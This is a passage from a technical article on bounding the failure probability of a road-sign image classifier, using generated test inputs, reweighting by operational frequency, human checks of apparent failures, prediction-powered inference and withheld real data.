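The operational failure probability is λ = Σ h(R) p(R), and each term equals h(R)/n(R) times n(R) p(R). Replacing every ratio h(R)/n(R) with the largest one can only increase the sum, so

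λ ≤ ln(1/α) × max h(R)/n(R).

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the five classes had 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests. When the six-test class gained 0.1 in frequency, the formula gave 0.051, but the exact limit is 0.102 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), or 0.040, because exp(−np) is a poor approximation for so few tests. After the 300 extra tests in that class, the weak point is the class with 234 tests. If its frequency rises from 0.078 to 0.178, the formula gives 0.0023, although Bishop and Povyakalo's table lists 0.0022.

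The same calculation gives the number of tests drawn at operational frequencies that would produce the same bound as the old tests. In the winter sign example, only 30 of the 3,000 latent draws fell in region D, and the bound of 0.0050 is what 600 tests at operational frequencies would give. To bring the bound back to 0.0010, the tester needs 600 more draws without failures: 150 from B, 330 from C and 120 from D.

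Using an average ratio instead of the largest is unsafe because it can make the limit too low. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger uses an average, multiplying ln(1/α) by the sum of h(R)²/n(R). For the five classes it gives about 0.006, but the exact limit is 0.040.

Haensel and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. After t clean tests of a class, they estimate its failure probability as 1/(2 + t), known as Laplace's rule of succession, and average these estimates, weighted by frequency. The result depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the inputs. With 3,000 clean tests, the estimate is 0.0003 for a single class but 0.031 for 100 equally common classes with 30 tests each, because the rule assumes before any testing that each class could have any failure probability. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is 0.0010 in both cases.

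### When some tests fail

The derivation covers only runs without failures. A tester who has the generator can avoid this limitation by running new tests, each time picking a region with probability equal to its operational frequency and drawing a latent vector inside it. The number of failures in these tests is binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies directly.

If people had to check every old result by hand, the tester may want to reuse them. The tester can simulate operation by picking a region in the same way and taking the next unused result from that region, in the original order. The 30 tests in region D will last for about 600 simulated inputs, and the tester can draw new inputs if a region runs out. The tester has to fix the number of simulated inputs beforehand, as with any binomial test.

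A separate bound for each region is also valid but much looser. Suppose 3,000 tests follow the winter frequencies, and the only failure is among the 150 tests in region D. Splitting the 5% error equally among the four regions and adding their weighted Clopper-Pearson bounds gives 0.0065. If the tester picked the region at random for each test, the pooled bound is 0.0016.

The level of detail in failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log records only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad use the "fidelity" of operational data to mean this level of detail, not how closely test frequencies match real use. They take the same conservative Bayesian approach as Salako and Zhao.

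In their scenario, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in a given bound. As long as the monitor has not failed, the assessor needs the same number of failure-free decisions whether or not the log distinguishes the types of failure. After one failure, an assessor whose log doesn't distinguish them can regain 95% confidence with a finite number of further failure-free decisions. An assessor who knows the type of the failure, and has assumed only that the total failure probability has some small minimum, loses all confidence in the bound and can never regain it.

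With the detailed log, the required number of clean decisions is infinite because the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. A single needless intervention then proves that the monitor is not a good one, whereas a failure of unknown type does not. If the assessor also assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, the required number becomes finite again. The infinite requirement therefore comes partly from allowing an implausible belief, but it does show that treating a coarse log cautiously can still lead to an optimistic claim.

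For the sign classifier, it matters which region each failure came from. One failure in 10,000 field signs gives an estimated overall failure rate of 0.0001. If that failure was in region D, which contained only 500 of the signs, the estimated rate there is 0.002, and the overall rate will rise as longer nights make region D more common.

### When the frequencies are unknown

A tester may know only a range for each region's frequency, estimated from field counts. If 50 of 1,000 independent field images fall in region D, for example, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 0.063. Because the overall failure probability is a weighted sum, the tester can easily find the frequencies within these ranges that make it highest. The tester gives every region its lowest frequency, then assigns what is left to the region with the highest failure probability until that region reaches its upper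 limit, then to the next highest, and so on.

| Region | Conditional failure probability | Lowest frequency | Highest frequency | Worst profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The worst profile gives a total of 0.0068, and the most favourable one gives 0.00167. To get a bound instead of an estimate, the tester does the same calculation with upper limits on the failure probabilities and divides the allowed error between the frequencies and the failure rates.

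Bishop and Povyakalo treat the case in which the tester knows only that no class makes up more than a share h_max of operation. For a target q, every region then needs

n = (h_max/q) × ln(1/α)

clean tests. With 100 regions, none above 5% of operation, a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 150 tests per region, or 15,000 in all. That is five times as many as with known frequencies.

With no knowledge of the frequencies, h_max is 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst region's failure probability bounds the total for any weights. In the sign example this bound is 0.05, which is valid for the winter frequencies but about ten times too high. Showing that no region is worse than 0.001 takes 2,995 failure-free tests in every region. The correction for many regions, which raised this number to 7,598 for 100 regions, is needed when a tester certifies some regions while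 others fail. It is unnecessary here because one failure in any region is enough to reject the claim, so a network with even one region worse than 0.001 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The worst-region bound still requires the regions to cover the inputs seen in operation, and the mix of inputs within each region to match operation. For example, if every sign on some road were half hidden, the classifier would fail on 10% of them, twice the worst region's rate.

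Sometimes the failure rate of the worst group is the right measure even when the weights are known. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A detector that misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸ roughly meets that target on average if both groups are equally common, but it misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. Reweighting can't settle whether that is acceptable, so he requires the target to hold for each group.

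### Representative tests or fault-finding tests

Software testers have disagreed about the value of partition testing, in which the tester divides a program's inputs into regions and runs some tests in each. Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor argued in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) that when the tests pass, this method adds little to confidence compared with random sampling. They found it more valuable when the regions are narrow, target expected faults and have a good chance of containing failures.

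In 1991, Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed that partition testing can be more or less likely than random testing to find at least one failure, depending on how the failures are spread over the groups. It is never less likely if the groups are equally large and get equal numbers of tests. Latent cells of equal mass count as equally large when the comparison is with random draws from the latent density, but not when it is with operational sampling, because the cells' operational frequencies differ.

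Wiesbrock favors representative testing and regards combinatorial tests as invalid for judging a learned classifier unless the tester adds information about frequencies. Dong and colleagues remove much of the conflict by distinguishing debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which tries to estimate how often they occur. The table compares three allocations for the winter sign classifier. The bounds in the last column apply to an improved version that passes every test.

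| Allocation of tests | Chance that 100 tests find a failure | 95% bound after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operational frequencies | 39% | 0.0010 |
| Equal numbers per region | 79% | 0.0020 |
| All in region D | 99.4% | 0.95 |

Testing only region D gives the best chance of finding a failure, but it supports almost no claim about operation, since the classifier could fail every time in the other regions. Compared with allocating tests by operational frequency, equal allocation doubles both the chance of finding a failure and the bound. This seems reasonable early in development, unless the failures are in common conditions. If the classifier failed only in region A, at a rate of 0.01, 100 tests would find a failure 39% of the time when allocated by operational frequency and 22% of the time when allocated equally.

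Combinatorial tests are harder to reuse for assessment. A set that covers every pair of sections for ten latent variables may contain only a few dozen tests, which leaves nearly all of the 59,049 cells empty. Reweighting can't supply failure rates for the empty cells. The tester would have to merge the cells into a few coarse regions and draw random samples from each one.

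## Are the sampled failures real, and can labelled data correct the estimate?

Reweighting changes how much each failure counts, but it assumes that every counted failure is real. A class-conditional generator sometimes produces a speed limit sign when the program requests a stop sign. The program then counts the classifier's correct answer, "speed limit", as a failure.

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right answer for each input. It is most serious where true failures are rare. If 0.2% of the images in region A show the wrong sign and all of them count as failures, the tester measures 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021, which is 21 times the classifier's true failure probability of 0.0001. The same generator errors would only raise region D's figure from 0.05 to 0.052. More samples don't help, because the estimate for A converges to 0.0021.

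The opposite mistake, recording a failure as a pass, is harder to notice. For example, the program records a pass if the generator is asked for a stop sign but draws a speed limit sign, and the classifier answers "stop sign". To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 passes is such a failure, people have to inspect 2,995 random passes and find no failures. This takes about 85 minutes at the speed of the people who checked Byun and Rayadurgam's digits.

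### How often generated tests are invalid

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They compared five test generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but some of the images no longer showed the class the generator had started from. The validators' results matched the assessors' judgments 78% of the time.

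Both validators use a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. With one of them, the tester chooses what share of ordinary images to reject, such as 1%. The rejected images will be the most unusual ones, so if the classifier fails on 0.1% of ordinary images, all of those failures could be among them. A validator is useful for deciding which images people should look at first, but using it to discard failures may remove real ones.

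An older study, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), found much higher rates of invalid tests. On average, 42% of the tests from three tools were invalid, and one tool produced only invalid tests. This study also used a VAE to judge validity, and the tools altered the pixels of existing images instead of sampling a latent space.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, searched StyleGAN's latent space for images just past a classifier's decision boundary, collected 25 per setting, and asked people to judge them. People accepted 11 of the 25 handwritten digits (44%), 13 of the CIFAR-10 photographs (52%) and 23 of the Fashion MNIST clothing images (92%).

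The main purpose of their experiment was to test truncation, which pulls each vector w in one of StyleGAN's deeper latent spaces towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 0.6, people accepted 20 of the 25 digits (80%). The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for 44% and 80% overlap slightly (24% to 65% and 59% to 93%), but results also improved on the other two data sets.

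Truncation is a poor remedy when estimating a failure probability, because it changes the distribution that the probability refers to. If a tester shrank a single normal latent variable by the same factor of 0.6, a failure that occurs beyond 4 would need an original draw beyond 6.67. Its probability would fall from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, even though the classifier had not improved.

### Why rare-event searches find generator errors

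A rare-event search looks for latent vectors with ever lower failure scores, so it will favour the generator's errors, which have very low scores. When the generator draws a perfect speed limit sign in response to a request for a stop sign, the classifier confidently labels it a speed limit. The stop-sign score is then far below the speed-limit score, further than in most real mistakes, where the classifier is usually less confident.

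Altering latent vectors can also take them outside the range that the generator learned to handle. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in GIFTbench, a tool that tests classifiers with images from diffusion models. GIFTbench repeatedly adds a little normal noise to the starting vector and keeps the versions that bring the classifier closer to failing. Each addition increases the variance, and GIFTbench never scales the vector back down. It clips extreme values, but this makes the distribution less normal and doesn't restore the vectors' original lengths.

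Weissl and colleagues count a vector as out of range if its squared length exceeds the 99th percentile for a standard normal vector. When there are many latent variables, this limit is very close to the average squared length. With 10,000, a 3.3% increase in variance puts half of the vectors beyond it. Weissl and colleagues calculate that, with the noise sizes in GIFTbench's published settings, a vector is more likely than not to be out of range by the end of a typical search, which took 28 rounds for photographs and 9 for driving scenes. The search doesn't penalise broken images, so it can score well by making the generator produce them.

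People also judged whether the images still showed the requested object. They said yes for 46% of GIFTbench's images, 29% of those from Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN's latent vectors, and 79% of those from HyNeA, the paper's own method. HyNeA leaves the starting noise alone and trains a small extra network that steers the diffusion model. The percentages are rough because just 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was only fair, and they judged GIFTbench on two classes and the other tools on ten.

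These are shares of valid images among tests that a search selected, so they do not show how often a random latent draw gives a bad image. The drift in length is also avoidable, because the shrinking step in subset simulation keeps the vectors at their normal length, and importance weights correct for a proposal that produces too many long ones. But neither method separates generator errors from classifier errors. In region A, even a perfect sampler of the apparent failures would return generator errors 95% of the time, so the tester would have to inspect about 2,000 samples to estimate the rate of real failures with a 10% relative error.

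### Checking failures in proportion to weight

The tester can correct the estimate by having people look at the apparent failures. Let wᵢ be the importance weight of apparent failure i, and let tᵢ be 1 if a person confirms that the classifier was wrong and 0 if the generator was. The real share of the estimated failure probability is

v = Σ wᵢ tᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the apparent failures,

and the corrected estimate is P̂ × v.

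If people check only some of the apparent failures, the tester should pick each one with probability proportional to its weight. A picked image is then a real failure with probability v, so the fraction that people confirm estimates v directly. Picking with equal chances can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 10,000 weighted draws give 1,000 apparent failures. Of these, 900 are broken images far from the centre of latent space, with a weight of 0.001 each, and 100 are real failures, with a weight of 0.02 each. The weights add up to 2.9, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.00029. The real failures hold 69% of the weight, so the corrected estimate is 0.0002. A tester who picked images with equal chances would find that 10% are real and report 0.000029, about seven times too low.

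The bound must include the uncertainty in the share of apparent failures that are real. Suppose a million plain draws from region A give 2,100 apparent failures, and people check 200 of them at random and confirm 10. The estimated failure probability is 0.0021 × 0.05 = 0.000105. For a 95% bound, the tester splits the 5% allowed error equally between the two rates. The upper Clopper-Pearson limits at 97.5% confidence are 0.0022 for the rate of apparent failures and 0.090 for the real share, and their product gives a bound of about 0.0002. Checking all 2,100 images would take about an hour and confirm roughly 100 failures, which would lower the bound to about 0.00012.

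With plain draws, the number confirmed is binomial and the product is a valid bound. With weighted draws, a few heavy failures may be picked repeatedly, and the binomial formula counts every repeat as new information. The 1,000 failures in the earlier example have an effective sample size of about 206, so the formula is roughly right for 50 checks but understates the uncertainty for 500. For more precision, one can check all 1,000 and apply a bound for capped weights to the confirmed ones.

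Human inspectors also make mistakes. If 95% of the images are generator errors and an inspector wrongly confirms 3% of those as real failures, the measured share of real failures rises from 4.8% to 7.6%.

Unreadable images are a harder case. If people reject every image they can't label, they will throw out some of the dark and half-hidden signs in regions C and D, and a car on a real road still has to react to those. It seems best to report two failure probabilities, one that counts unreadable images as failures and one that leaves them out.

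### Testing a region with real signs

Checking the generated images removes the generator's errors from the count, but the tester needs labelled real images from the region to find out whether the classifier fails equally often on real signs. A random sample of field images from the region also has the right mix of conditions, which the latent draws may not have.

The tester needs only enough real images to notice if the latent estimate is badly wrong, which is fewer than measuring the failure probability afresh would take. Suppose the latent estimate for region B is 0.001 and the real rate is 0.01. If the tester raises an alarm at two or more failures among 299 labelled signs, they will detect the error 80% of the time. If the latent estimate is right, they will raise a false alarm 3.7% of the time.

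| Region | Latent estimate | Real rate to detect | Real signs to label | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 299 | 2 failures | 3.7% | 80% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 628 | 3 failures | 2.6% | 95% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 200 | 6 failures | 1.6% | 81% |
| A | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,994 | 2 failures | 3.7% | 80% |

In the winter example, a quarter of the signs the car meets are in region B, so the tester would need to collect about 1,200 field images to find 299 from B, but would only need to label those 299. The row for C covers the branches example, where the latent estimate was four times too low.

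If none of the 299 signs fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 0.01. Showing that it is below 0.001 would take 2,995 signs without a failure, and the tester would then have a bound that doesn't depend on the generator. The number of labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate, so real data can fairly easily catch a large error in the estimate for region B or C but can hardly confirm the estimate for A.

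Labels on real images can also be wrong. If 1% of them are, 299 signs will contain about three false failures, enough to raise the alarm. A second person should therefore check every sign where the classifier and the label disagree.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to get more out of a few labels. It combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one, for which a model predicts the missing values. Let Z be 1 if the classifier fails on a real sign and 0 otherwise, and let g(W) be a prediction of Z from the image W alone. With L labelled and U unlabelled signs, the estimate of the failure probability is

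λ̂ = (c/U) Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) Σ (Zⱼ − c g(Wⱼ)),

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled signs and the second over the labelled ones. The labelled signs measure the average error of the predictions, and the formula removes that error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this estimator to judge automatic evaluation metrics, and explains that it is unbiased for any fixed c, however bad the predictions. At c = 0, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out, it becomes the ordinary failure rate on the labelled signs. With the best choice of c, its variance is never higher than that.

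Both samples have to come from operation, so generated images can't replace the unlabelled field images. But the generator can supply the predictions. If g(W) is the latent failure estimate for the region containing W, and c is 1, the first term equals the reweighted sum from the previous section. The second term corrects errors that reweighting can't, including the wrong mix in region C. On average, it moves the winter estimate from 0.0048 to the true 0.0108.

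It doesn't save many labels, however. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share of about R², the fraction of the variation in Z that they explain. In the example R² is only 1.8%, because a sign's region is a weak predictor of whether the classifier will fail on that sign.

A second, stronger classifier can predict failures better by flagging the signs on which it disagrees with the tested classifier. For rare failures, R² is then roughly the share of failures it flags times the share of its flags that are right. Suppose the failure probability is 0.001 and the second classifier flags 80% of the failures. If it also flags 0.1% of the signs that the tested classifier gets right, R² is 36%, and reaching a 10% relative error takes about 64,000 labels instead of 99,900. If it flags 1% of those signs, R²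 is only 6%.

The confidence interval can also be wrong. The usual interval assumes the estimate is roughly normal, but for rare events the labelled sample may not contain any of the failures that the predictions missed. Suppose the second classifier was trained on the same archive as the first and shares most of its blind spots, so that it flags only a fifth of the failures and raises no false flags. In 45% of samples of 1,000 labelled signs, none of the missed failures appears, and the correction term and its estimated variance are both zero. The tester then reports a failure probability of 0.0002 with a tiny margin of error, when the true value is 0.001.

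*Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which items to label, reports this kind of problem in practice. On the ULB data set, where the event is rare, its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

A tester can avoid the trap by using the count of missed failures to bound their probability. If 1,000 labels reveal no missed failures, that probability is below 0.003 at 95% confidence, so the total failure probability is below 0.0032. But 1,000 labels without any failures would give a bound of 0.003 without the predictions, so the predictions don't improve the bound.

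### Weighting images by a density ratio

Another approach keeps the generated images and weights each one by how much more common it is in reality. Aditya Grover and colleagues proposed this correction for generative models in 2019. The weight is the density ratio that Diefenbacher and colleagues estimate, r̂(x) = C(x)/(1 − C(x)), where C(x) is a trained classifier's probability that image x is real. The corrected failure probability is

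λ̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ), summed over N generated images,

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the tested network fails on image xᵢ and 0 otherwise. In principle this corrects region weights and the mix inside regions at the same time, without anyone having to name the conditions. It can also remove some invalid images, because a broken image that never occurs on the road should get a ratio near zero. A perfect speed limit made in response to a request for a stop sign looks like any real speed limit and keeps its weight, so people still have to check the labels.

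As before, the real images have to be collected in operation. C also has to be accurate as a probability, especially for images that the generator produces too rarely. If C is 0.50 when it should be 0.51, the ratio is off by 4%, but if C is 0.98 when it should be 0.99, the ratio is 49 instead of 99.

The ratios are unlikely to be accurate for rare failures. If one image in 1,000 is a failure, a mistake in C on the failures hardly changes the classifier's average training error, so training does little to correct it. The usual check, that the ratios average 1 over the generated images, doesn't detect this problem. In the winter example, ratios of 0.71, 1.25, 2.22 and 5 for regions A to D average exactly 1 but give an estimate of 0.0048 instead of 0.0108.

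Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study generators that do not cover the real distribution. Images from VAEs and generative adversarial networks probably lie on a thinner set than real images do, so the density ratio is undefined for real images off that set, and reweighting fails. They prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the real data the generator does not cover. No calculation on synthetic data, however much there is, can distinguish such a classifier from a good one.

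They also built such a classifier, using 32,200 synthetic counterparts of ImageNet photographs, produced by four image generators. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on the synthetic images and 99.25% on the real ones. A network like this wouldn't arise by accident, and across ordinary networks the synthetic and real error rates rose and fell together. Synthetic tests are therefore reasonable for ranking networks, but they don't support a failure probability near 0.001. At that level, if the tests leave 1% of operation uncovered, failures there can outweigh everything the tester measured.

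### Estimating the true error from synthetic data

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, combine a few labelled real samples with a generator. Their method, OSYN, divides the input space into K areas, each centred on one labelled sample. It generates many synthetic points and keeps those that maximize a lower bound on the true error. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

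true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + D) − √D)².

F is the network's average error on the synthetic points, and ε is the average difference in error between synthetic and real points in the same area. D shrinks as the number of synthetic points grows. The term B allows for the small number of real samples. If the error is 0 or 1 on each point and the synthetic points are spread equally over the areas, it is

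B = √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2K)).

The theorem requires F to be at least ε + B, which is almost never true for rare failures. With 100 labelled samples and δ₂ = 0.05, B is 0.12, so the bound is informative only if the network fails on more than 12% of the synthetic points. Reducing B to 0.001 would require about 1.5 million labelled real samples. The paper reports better estimates than existing methods on simulated and tabular data, but a method that works at an error rate of 20% can be useless at 0.1%.

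It is also a lower bound, so it can show that a network is worse than some limit, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Hoang Thanh and colleagues prove an upper bound for very large samples, but it weights the real error in each region by the share of generated data that falls there, instead of the share of real data. Their algorithm makes a similar substitution when it estimates how much real data falls in each region. They consider this acceptable for a high-quality generator. For the winter signs, the substitution would bring back the region masses that reweighting was meant to replace.

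### Why some real data has to be withheld

All of these corrections use real data, and checking against that data does not work if the generator has already learned from it. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) demonstrates this for oversampling, which adds synthetic examples of a rare class before training a classifier. The standard check is whether the nearest real neighbour of each synthetic point belongs to the rare class. But most oversamplers create a point by interpolating between two real examples of that class, so its nearest neighbour is often one of those two, and the point passes automatically.

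They split each class into two halves, generated points from one half and looked for each point's nearest neighbour in the other. To compare this split check with the standard one, they hid real examples of the rare class and used them as ground truth. Across 1,040 combinations of method and class imbalance on four data sets, the standard check underestimated the share of invalid points in 96% to 99% of cases, while the split check was off by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. On three medical data sets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 oversampling methods passed the standard check, and none passed the split check.

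One of those methods, from their own research group, had the standard check built in and passed it perfectly, but the split check put up to 88% of its points in the common class.

Hassanat and colleagues also prove a more general limit. For any statistic computed from the training sample and the synthetic points, there are two populations that give almost the same values of the statistic but differ completely in whether the synthetic points are valid. The populations differ only in a part of the space that the sample probably missed. This is a worst case, and their definition of "invalid" is harsh, because it covers any point in an area where the common class dominates. Real examples of the rare class also failed their check, at rates of 18% to 84%. So the percentages don't carry over to test images, but the argument for withholding does.

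For the sign classifier, a VAE validator trained on the same archive as the generator is much like the parent check. If the archive has no snow, the generator never produces snowy signs and the validator would probably reject them, so the validator would not reveal that snow is missing. In 2021, Dola and colleagues built a VAE into the test search, which then produced 5.6 times as many valid digits, but the same VAE decided which digits were valid.

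The tester should therefore set aside some labelled field images before training the generator, the validator, the density-ratio classifier or the network under test. The tester has to split the images by drive rather than by frame, because two frames of the same sign are nearly identical and a withheld frame could otherwise have a near copy in the training set. If the tester adjusts the generator until the latent estimates agree with the results on the withheld signs, those signs have become training data, and the next check needs new ones.
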